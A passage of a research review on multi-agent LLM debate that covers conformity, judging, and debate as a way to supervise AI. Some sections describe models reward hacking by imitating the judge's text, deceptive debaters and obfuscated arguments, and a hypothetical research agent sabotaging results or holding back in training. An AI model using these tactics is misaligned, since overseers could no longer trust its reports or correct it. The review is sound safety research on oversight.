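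Wynn and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence of social influence. Conformity, in which an agent moves towards other agents' answers because they hold them, regardless of the evidence, would produce this pattern. But a reasonable agent would also change its mind more often when it stood alone. When three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, as in the opening section's example, a lone dissenter is right on only 30% of the questions that split them, so it should usually switch if it cannot check the answer. Switching would cause some harmful flips, but it would correct more errors than it caused.

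An isolated agent may also abandon a correct answer because of the arguments it reads, since two oppose its answer and only its own supports it. Another possible cause is the difficulty of the questions. A correct agent tends to be alone on hard questions, where its first answer may have been partly luck, so it would sometimes switch to a wrong answer if it answered again without seeing its peers' responses. Separating these explanations requires agents that revise without seeing their peers' responses, and this experiment had none.

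Isolation of the correct agent explains the wrong consensus in the table, meaning agreement of all agents on an incorrect answer, better than it explains the drop in accuracy. In a group of three, a correct agent is already outvoted if the other two agree on a wrong answer. If it switches to their answer, the vote becomes unanimous but the result stays the same. Discussion can turn a correct result into a wrong one only if an agent abandons a correct answer that another agent shares, or if all three answers differ and the vote has to break a tie. An isolated agent's switch still does harm, because it hides the disagreement that would have warned the user.

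### Telling agents that correct answers pay

Wynn and colleagues also tested whether agents were being sycophantic, meaning that they favoured answers that matched what others believed. Political scientists have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when correct answers earn money. The team adapted this approach by telling the agents that a correct answer earned a payoff of one, an incorrect answer earned nothing, and their goal was to maximise the total.

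Harmful flips did not become significantly less likely, regardless of how many peers agreed with the agent, and in many cases they became more frequent. This is evidence against a simple remedy, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy as the cause. The payoff existed only in the prompt, which may be too weak to override a habit learned in training. The result is also what one would expect if agents defer because they treat disagreement as a sign of error. Such an agent already treats switching as more likely to produce the right answer, so an instruction to be right gives it no reason to stop switching.

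The experiments show that discussion can replace correct answers with wrong ones, and that lack of support for the correct answer makes this more likely. They do not show how much of the loss comes from the number of opponents, what the opponents write, or simply answering a second time. Wynn and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism fits all their models and tasks.

### How accurate a group can be before debate lowers its average

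Even agents that correct errors more readily than they adopt them can lose accuracy overall, because a strong group has many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which the balance tips. Let $p$ be the average agent's accuracy before a round, $a$ the probability that a wrong agent makes a corrective flip and $b$ the probability that a correct agent makes a harmful flip. After the round, expected accuracy is

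$$p_{\text{new}} = p + (1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is lower than $p$ exactly when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the correct answer with probability $a = 0.3$ and a correct agent switches to a wrong one with probability $b = 0.1$. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. A group that starts at 85% accuracy gains 4.5 points from wrong agents switching (30% of 15) and loses 8.5 from correct agents switching (10% of 85), so its accuracy falls to 81%. A group that starts at 60% gains 12 points and loses 6, so it rises to 66%. After a second round, the first group is at 78.6% and the second at 69.6%. Both keep moving towards 75% in later rounds but never cross it.

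A debate might therefore help a model on hard questions and harm the same model on easy ones. A raw count of flips can also mislead. If 85% of agents start out correct, harmful flips will outnumber corrective ones even though each wrong agent is three times as likely as a correct one to change its answer.

The derivation assumes that both rates are constant, regardless of how many peers are correct. The isolation effect contradicts this assumption, and the consequences can be large. At the opposite extreme, a lone dissenter among three independent agents always gives in. The average agent's accuracy then rises from 70% to 78.4% in a strong group and falls from 40% to 35.2% in a weak one. With constant rates, strong groups would instead lose accuracy and weak groups would gain it. The threshold also describes the average agent, not the vote. The formula is safer for interpreting debates with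 measured flip rates than for predicting debates among new models or on new questions.

### Agents that revise alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran the missing control by comparing debate with revision alone. In every condition, ten copies of one model gave a first answer, revised it twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the second, agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer and more crowded prompt changes answers by itself.

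The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with large and unusual numbers, and from the harder science, logic and accounting parts of MMLU. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics: Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
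| Mathematics: Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exam questions: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exam questions: Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exam questions: Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate scored below solitary revision in all six rows and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The gap between debate and the better control was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but not for Llama. The first row covers Qwen's answers to 1,017 mathematics problems, while the other five cover 100 questions each, so small differences in those five deserve little weight.

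The flip rates from the same debates can go straight into the formula for the threshold.

| Task and model | Corrective flips (% of wrong answers) | Harmful flips (% of correct answers) | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73 |
| Mathematics: Ministral-3-8B | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13 |
| Mathematics: Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42 |
| Exam questions: Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59 |
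| Exam questions: Ministral-3-8B | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54 |
| Exam questions: Llama-3.1-8B | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42 |

Debate ended with lower accuracy than a single agent in the two rows where the single agent's accuracy was above the threshold (Ministral on mathematics and Llama on exam questions), and with higher accuracy in the other four. This is only a consistency check, because the rates were calculated from the same debates they are meant to explain, and all three models started within four points of their thresholds on exam questions.

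Qwen's mathematics results show why favourable flip rates are not enough to establish that agents learn from one another. Wrong agents switched to the correct answer at nearly three times the rate at which correct agents abandoned it, and accuracy more than doubled. But agents that revised alone did slightly better, and agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems did better still. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that individual agents' gains are lost in the final vote. A simpler explanation is that second and third attempts help whether or not an agent reads its peers' responses, so many of the corrections made during debate would have happened anyway. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated reasoning may also have helped by containing useful arithmetic or examples of the required format.

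The controls also show that agents can lose correct answers without conforming. Ministral's mathematics score was 27.6 points lower after debate than after solitary revision. Unrelated text accounts for 17.0 of those points, which suggests that much of the loss came from adding text to the prompt. Peers' answers to the problem account for the other 10.6. The agents also agreed less after debate. On average, 42.3% of them shared the most common answer, compared with 55.2% after solitary revision.

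The results for Qwen and Llama fit the idea of conformity much better. On exam questions, 81.7% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after solitary revision and 90.1% did after debate, while accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.7%. For Llama, agreement rose from 64.0% to 79.6% and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0%. Unrelated text produced no such rise in agreement, so the cause must be the peers' responses to the same question. Two peers were enough to produce high conformity. These results are stronger evidence than the isolation effect because the comparison holds the questions fixed. They don't establish whether agents were swayed by the majority itself or by its arguments, and the agents always saw the most confident peer first, which may have given that peer extra influence.

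Counting the questions on which a group produces the correct answer but votes for another can overstate how much knowledge it loses. After debate, at least one of ten Llama agents had the correct answer on 69.3% of the exam questions, but the vote returned it on only 45.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the difference as knowledge the group discarded. But with four options, ten agents guessing independently would include the correct answer 94% of the time, so its presence is weak evidence that any agent knew it. The measure is better evidence of lost knowledge in mathematics, where a correct number is hard to guess. Ministral groups produced the correct answer on 53.0% of mathematics problems and returned it on 20.7%.

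### Losing an answer that is already in the prompt

Conformity is harder to excuse when agents can check who is right. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether a student's answer was correct, with the reference answer in the prompt. Three of these models gave independent verdicts and then criticized one another for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as they agreed. If they never agreed, the majority verdict stood.

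In all seven main configurations, the debate was less accurate than its strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. The most accurate configuration, three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The largest loss came from grouping Qwen3-4B with two weaker models. The benchmarks provide almost 65,000 verdicts per configuration, so even the smallest difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

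Agents that agreed on a correct verdict at the start kept it, because agreement ended the debate. When graders initially disagreed in the Qwen3-4B debates, a correct grader yielded to incorrect reasoning in 35 to 40% of cases. Laddha and colleagues blame the instruction to criticize, which leads an agent to doubt a correct verdict when two peers argue against it. A bare "correct" or "incorrect" verdict also gives the agents little to discuss.

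That account needs the same qualification as the isolation effect. With only two possible verdicts, a correct grader outnumbered two to one would lose a majority vote even without a debate. Part of the deficit may instead come from the more random copies, which could be worse graders. Comparing the debate with one strong grader doesn't settle this, but comparing it with a vote among the same three agents would help. The result is still clear enough as practical evidence, because the debate made more mistakes than the single grader while using several times as many model calls, on a task close to those that developers automate when they supervise other models.

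### Logic puzzles with stronger models

The most favourable results come from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study whose agents included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each puzzle, the agents must work out every player's role from the players' statements. A player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The agents first propose a full solution, then argue about one player at a time and revise that player's role, and finally vote on each player separately.

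The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose sharply, from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The average agent improved from 35.3% to 77.1% with four players and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight. The group did worse than its average member both before and after the debate, probably because voting on each player separately can produce a solution that no agent proposed. The group's low starting score makes its gain look more dramatic than the agents' own improvement.

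It is unclear how much of the improvement came from discussion. Wu and colleagues compare accuracy before and after debate, but they do not test an agent that revises its answer without discussion. The procedure makes agents return to the puzzle player by player, and an agent that worked through the same steps alone might also have improved, as Qwen did in the mathematics experiment above.

Their records of individual changes are more informative about conformity. An agent that began a round in a correct majority finished with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. For agents that began in a wrong majority, the figure was 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the groups. Flip rates therefore depend heavily on the rest of the group's answers and on the model, contrary to the constant-rate assumption. Reversals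 of a wrong majority were rare, but they were the changes most strongly associated with a correct final solution.

Some evidence suggests that arguments also matter, not only the number of agents who hold each answer. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the agents' reasoning. Agents that responded to that reasoning rationally, for instance by following well-supported arguments, ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while those that did not were correct less than 55% of the time, with one exception among the models. The rating model may have found arguments sounder when they led to the right answer, so this association does not prove that good reasoning caused the corrections. It does suggest that a stronger agent is better at distinguishing a reason to change its mind from mere opposition.

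### When corrective flips win, and what remains untested

Corrective flips sometimes outnumber harmful ones. Across 23 open models of up to 109 billion parameters, Ferreira and colleagues counted corrective flips in 7.6% of agent–problem pairs and harmful flips in 4.0%. If those agents started at about 80% accuracy, the average for single agents in that study, debate corrected roughly 38% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of correct ones. At those rates, harmful flips would outnumber corrective ones only if initial accuracy were above about 88%.

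This contradicts the losses on common-sense questions in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Wynn and colleagues compared debate with a vote, and debate also trailed a vote on that benchmark in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. The direction of the flips still differs, and the choice of models is a likely reason. The experiments with the worst losses relied heavily on Mistral-7B, which scored 34% on exam questions. An agent that weak makes many confident errors and has little ability to recognize a better argument.

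All three models in that 2025 study are small and old. None of the six studies tests a frontier model of 2026. The closest are the smaller GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models in the logic puzzles and the larger open models that Ferreira and colleagues tested. Better models may well make fewer harmful flips, as the contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite suggests, but they also start with more correct answers to lose. Under the constant-rate model, a group that is 95% accurate avoids losing accuracy only if its corrective-flip rate is at least 19 times its harmful-flip rate. If 5% of correct agents flipped in each round, at least 95% of wrong ones would have to switch to the right answer. The questions that a strong group still gets wrong are also likely to include those on which its members share the same mistake.

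## Debating to win, to agree or to inform

How readily an agent defends or gives up an answer depends partly on its instructions, since it has no reason to concede a point if told to win and little reason to hold out if told to reach agreement. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare these two kinds of debate with a collaborative kind that they propose. In competitive debate, two agents defend opposing answers before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents try to agree, as in Du and colleagues' standard procedure. In collaborative debate, each agent still defends an answer, but its task is to give the judge evidence the judge lacks, even when that evidence helps the other side.

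### Why a debater who wants to win may tell the judge nothing

Suppose two agents debate whether a text contains an error. Let $Y = 1$ if it does and $Y = 0$ if it does not. The judge knows the agents' first answers, $X_0$, and then reads a message $m$ from one of them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the judge should now place on an error:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X_0, m)}{P(Y=0 \mid X_0, m)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X_0)}{P(Y=0 \mid X_0)} \times \frac{P(m \mid Y=1, X_0)}{P(m \mid Y=0, X_0)}$$

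The last factor is how often the debater sends this message when there is an error, divided by how often it sends it when there is none. Suppose the judge starts out 70% sure there is an error. An honest debater reports a miscalculation in 60% of faulty texts and, by mistake, in 10% of sound ones. Its report multiplies the odds of an error by six, from 7:3 to 14:1, so the judge should now be 93% sure. A debater that argues only to win reports a miscalculation in every text, so the factor is one and the judge should remain 70% sure, however forceful the message is.

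Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Cheap talk can lead to a "babbling equilibrium", in which debaters send uninformative messages and the judge ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, because a debater gains nothing by informing a judge who ignores the messages, and the judge loses nothing by ignoring uninformative ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst equilibrium for the judge, competitive debate leaves the judge's error rate at $R_0$, the lowest rate the judge could reach from the first answers alone.

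This is a worst case, and other equilibria may exist in which competing debaters do inform the judge. The argument is also weaker when the judge can check a claim, because a debater who invents a quotation may then lose the debate. The theorem also cannot explain debates that leave a judge worse off than before. An ideal judge can always ignore the transcript, so such harm requires a judge that gives claims more weight than they deserve.

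### What agreement discards

Agents that seek consensus have no reason to mislead a judge, but they do have a reason to drop points they disagree on. For example, two agents might check a mathematics problem that must have a whole-number answer. Both find the wording clear and the arithmetic correct. One also notices that the answer is 12.5, but its partner doesn't see why this matters, so they drop the objection and agree that the problem is fine, even though the answer shows that it is flawed.

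Chen and colleagues write $\Phi(M)$ for the part of a transcript $M$ that survives this search for agreement. Since removing text cannot add information about the correct answer, an ideal judge does at least as well with the full transcript:

$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \geq R(X_0, M),$$

where $R$ is the judge's lowest possible error rate. The inequality is strict if the discarded dissent would sometimes have reversed the verdict. For a real judge the advantage is less certain, because the search for agreement can also remove false objections that would have misled it.

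A system can produce agreement by reducing the number of participants. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) had three open models discuss 20 economic and world events and forecast their effects. The forecasts converged most when a judge ranked the agents after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one. Silencing an agent may by itself narrow the spread of forecasts, and the study's main measures did not include accuracy, so the stronger consensus is not evidence that the forecasts were better.

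### What the ranking of the three incentives assumes

In the collaborative model, a debater's payoff is the information that its message adds about the correct answer. Chen and colleagues combine their results into a ranking of the judge's error rates $V$, where lower is better:

$$V_{\text{collaborative}} \leq V_{\text{consensus}} \leq R_0 = V_{\text{competitive}}$$

The comparison is uneven because it uses the worst equilibrium for competition but the best for consensus and collaboration. At its best equilibrium, competition could also bring the error rate below $R_0$, and the ranking would no longer follow. The proof also assumes that the collaborators write everything the consensus-seekers would have written before filtering.

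A deeper difficulty is that the model defines collaborators as agents whose goal is to inform the judge, so they are naturally useful. Designers still have to produce such agents, and prompting an LLM to collaborate does not change what it learned to do in training. The ranking is a good reason to test collaborative debate, but it doesn't predict the result.

### Finding errors in another model's answers

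Chen and colleagues ran their main test on RealMistake, a benchmark of model responses in which human annotators have marked the errors. They used 140 GPT-4 responses from each of three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets given requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. About 62% of the responses contain an error. Two models debated each response, and the first debater's model also acted as judge, so bias toward its own output may have influenced some verdicts.

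Their main measure was the F2 score. Let precision $P$ be the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall $R$ the share of faulty responses that the system flags. Then

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

which gives recall more weight than precision. The table shows F2 scores averaged over the three tasks and ten runs.

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better debater alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
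|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored between 10 and 38 points lower than the better debater alone. In a single run, a competitive debate between GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.9, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other and settled disagreements with little regard to who was right.

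Collaboration gained between two and three points with three of the pairs and lost 1.5 when GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral model. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini also scored slightly lower together than one did alone. The collaborative procedure had one unrelated advantage, because it skipped the debate whenever the first answers matched, while the competitive procedure debated every response. Adding this rule to competition improved its scores, but collaboration still scored higher with every pair. The rule also lets a shared mistake through without discussion.

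The F2 scores favor systems that flag many responses as faulty. A program that flagged every response would average 89.2, more than any model or form of debate in these experiments. In one run of the mathematics task with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the published scores imply that collaborative debate flagged 135 of the 140 responses and caught all 87 errors, while competitive debate flagged 84 and caught 56. Their F2 scores were 90.1 and 64.8. Yet 64% of the collaborative flags were right and 67% of the competitive ones, so the two differed mainly in how many responses they flagged.

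The evidence for collaboration is a little better on answerability, where the same pair caught ten more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone and raised three more false alarms. Thirteen extra flags placed at random would have caught seven or eight errors, so the result suggests a small but real gain.

The same caution applies to the results at equal compute. At about 14,700 tokens per response, collaborative debate had a higher F2 score than a vote of 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82, while one collaborative run scored 86.3. Discussion did better here than in most of the equal-compute tests in the earlier section, perhaps because the models differ. But asking each agent to find what the other missed may also produce more objections, which tends to raise F2. On competition mathematics, where the score is plain accuracy, two small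 models collaborating solved 20% of the problems and the better model alone solved 13.3%, a difference of two problems in a set of 30. Collaboration brought no gain on school mathematics.

Chen and colleagues cite a larger potential gain. An ideal judge who picked the right side of every disagreement would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. This upper limit is generous because, when a question has only two answers, one side of any disagreement must be right. Even pairing a model with a coin toss would let the ideal judge remove about half of its errors. The figures show that the models often err on different responses, which is necessary for a useful debate, but not that either model could explain which of them is right.

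### Quotation checks and self-audits

The collaborative prompt requires each debater to name two to four tests that would settle the question and apply them to both sides. The debater must quote the requirements it relies on, and a program compares each quotation with the source and labels it verified or unverified for the judge. The debater must also state its opponent's strongest correct point, name one way its own argument might fail, and give a confidence between 0 and 1.

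These duties address real faults, but they contributed little to the score. When Chen and colleagues removed the quotation checks, the confidence statements and the self-audits together, the average F2 score for Llama and GPT-4o-mini fell only from 86.2 to 85.6. A debater can quote a sentence from the source exactly and still misunderstand it, and misreading the requirements was one of the main faults of competitive debate. The checks may still help a person who needs to verify the verdict later.

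Scores for collaborative transcripts also seem to depend less on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama swapped places, which also changed the judge, the collaborative score in single runs went from 86.3 to 86.2 and the competitive score from 56.4 to 80.2. A hostile or faulty participant can lower a group's accuracy whatever incentive the designer intends.

### When a confident falsehood beats a calm truth

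A judge can fail even when one agent gives it the correct answer. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. A neutral agent received the true answer, that they can, and explained it without trying to persuade. Another agent received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully, with no sign of doubt. A third copy of the same model read both texts in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

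The experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten length limits, from 30 to 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge chose the falsehood and gave more weight to errors made with confidence. Let $c_i$ be the judge's confidence on question $i$. Their confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge picks the falsehood}]\; c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

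The value $c_i$ is the judge's stated confidence multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge errs on two questions out of ten. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.5 when it is right, the weighted error rate is 31%. If the two values are reversed, it is 12%. The plain error rate is 20% in both cases, but the first judge is more dangerous to rely on because it is more confident when it is wrong.

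All five judges sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when the texts had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter texts leave out details the judge needs and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to trick a model, so a test with only trick questions could miss the problem. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, kept stating fairly high confidence when it was wrong.

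The design doesn't show how many of these errors the forceful tone caused, because it had no condition in which the judge answered alone or both agents used the same tone. The false answers are common misconceptions, so the judge may have already believed some of them. There was also only one round, so the neutral agent couldn't point out flaws in the other text. The result is most relevant to systems in which a judge must decide which of two finished reports to believe, such as a cautious expert opinion and a confident sales document.

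### Debate as a way to supervise AI

People train AI systems partly by rewarding answers they approve of, which works only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed rewarding whichever of two equally capable debaters convinces a judge. The proposal assumes that a convincing lie is harder to construct than to refute. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, even when the judge knows far less than the debaters.

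The judge does not need to hear every possible argument. A single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which of them had the better position, because each player chooses moves with the likely replies in mind. Similarly, one line of argument between strong debaters may indicate who would win if they explored all the others. In theory, debate could lead a judge with limited time to the correct answer even on some problems whose full proofs are far too long to read. This result assumes that the debaters can cross-examine each other, play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, but real debaters make mistakes and have limited computing power.

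Tests with language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and judges did better when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding relevant passages. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, the judges were weaker than the debating models but had the same information, on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

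### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A more recent experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic running on the same model could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

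The table gives gains in macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores badly. The last two columns show what share of the judge's correct verdicts in the reviewed transcripts came after it had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Checked in consultancy (%) | Checked in debate (%) |
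|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when given a critique. With only five pairs, this pattern is a hypothesis to test on other models. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a simpler judge prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

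Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. A single independent critique may therefore provide most of the benefit of a debate with less computation. On the programming tasks, a second adviser arguing for its own solution did not help the larger Qwen pair as much as a critic did, so the gain seems to come from scrutiny and not from extra text. But the critic in this experiment was free to say what it believed. Where debate helped, the judge became about as accurate as the critic. This shows that a judge can learn from a sincere critic, which is easier than resisting a deceptive one.

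### People and models as judges

The original proposal was for debates judged by humans, who may respond to debate differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

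The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is modest. The debate condition appears, from the percentages, to have had about 90 judges, so that score has a standard error of about five points and is not clearly better than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Group scores rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight. Letting human judges discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not help.

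Results for model judges varied. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs and formed panels of three. Requiring a panel to agree on a verdict lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because many panels with a correct majority ended on the wrong answer. Voting avoided this loss, which is consistent with the argument about discarded dissent.

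### Training a model through debate

Most of these experiments use debate to judge answers that already exist. It is harder to know how well debate would supervise a model that trains for a long time on the judge's verdicts, because the model has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. This could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

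In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes to accept, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$, so the critic gained only when the solver lost. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results of this training.

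Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It learned to fill its solutions with authoritative language and text made to look as if it came from the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is more useful than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

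These results give some reason to be less pessimistic about competition. The critic was rewarded only for winning, yet it helped to keep the judge's verdicts reliable, perhaps because the judge could check claims about mathematics. In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. That limit can, however, prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

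One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. By the end of training, it rarely conceded anything, and it looked for ambiguities in the wording of the problem just as it did under a prompt that told it to attack. Training on the reward had overridden the instruction. Asking debaters to collaborate may work with a model as it stands, but the effect may not last if the model is then trained with a reward only for winning.

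### Arguments too long to check

Debate can fail even when both agents are strong and the judge is careful. A dishonest debater may offer what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that nobody can find the flaw in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. If the rules require the honest debater to find the flaw, the dishonest debater can avoid defeat by making the flaw harder to find.

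A newer design called prover–estimator debate tries to remove this advantage. One agent, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The estimator can then express doubt without locating the flaw. For example, if an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps and the estimator considers each one 99.9% likely, the chance that they all hold is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

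The same arithmetic shows why the method needs a further assumption. If the estimator gives each step a 99.99% chance of being correct instead of 99.9%, the conclusion becomes 90% likely. No judge could reliably tell which estimate is right for a single step, yet the two lead to opposite verdicts. Prover–estimator debate therefore works only for questions whose answers do not depend on such small changes. For other questions it should return no answer, which is safe, but the method is not useful if this happens often.

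### What a safety case for debate would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators, sets out what a safety case based on debate would require. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre without outside connections, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back a report before the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate, and its safety case would have to establish four claims.

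1. **The agent has learned to debate well.** Training must have brought it close to the best possible strategy. An agent could prevent this by avoiding certain successful arguments, so that training never reinforces them. The company would need evidence that the agent has not held back in this way, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable method for obtaining it.
2. **Debating well means being correct most of the time.** This requires a form of debate that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, and human judgments without large systematic errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but a bias shared by the judges gives debaters something to exploit.
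3. **The agent stays honest once it is in use.** The company would continue to debate its outputs and retrain it on the results, so that behaving well only during the original training would bring it no lasting benefit.
4. **The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.** The setting must tolerate a small share of wrong or even malicious outputs, because the training cannot rule them out.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases for AI alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to use theirs to justify a system after building it.

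The sketch also depends on low stakes, meaning that the possible loss between one retraining and the next is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad decision can cause a loss of at most $\rho$, and the system makes $k$ decisions before the next retraining, the total loss in that period is at most $\rho k$. For example, if a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and the system is retrained after every hundred decisions, the limit is £100,000, which a research group might accept. When one decision can kill a patient, retraining after the mistake is too late, however often it happens. A developer would then need evidence, before the first decision, that the system will behave in use as it did in training, and Buhl and colleagues expect that claim to be much harder to defend.

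## How a small shared bias becomes the group's position

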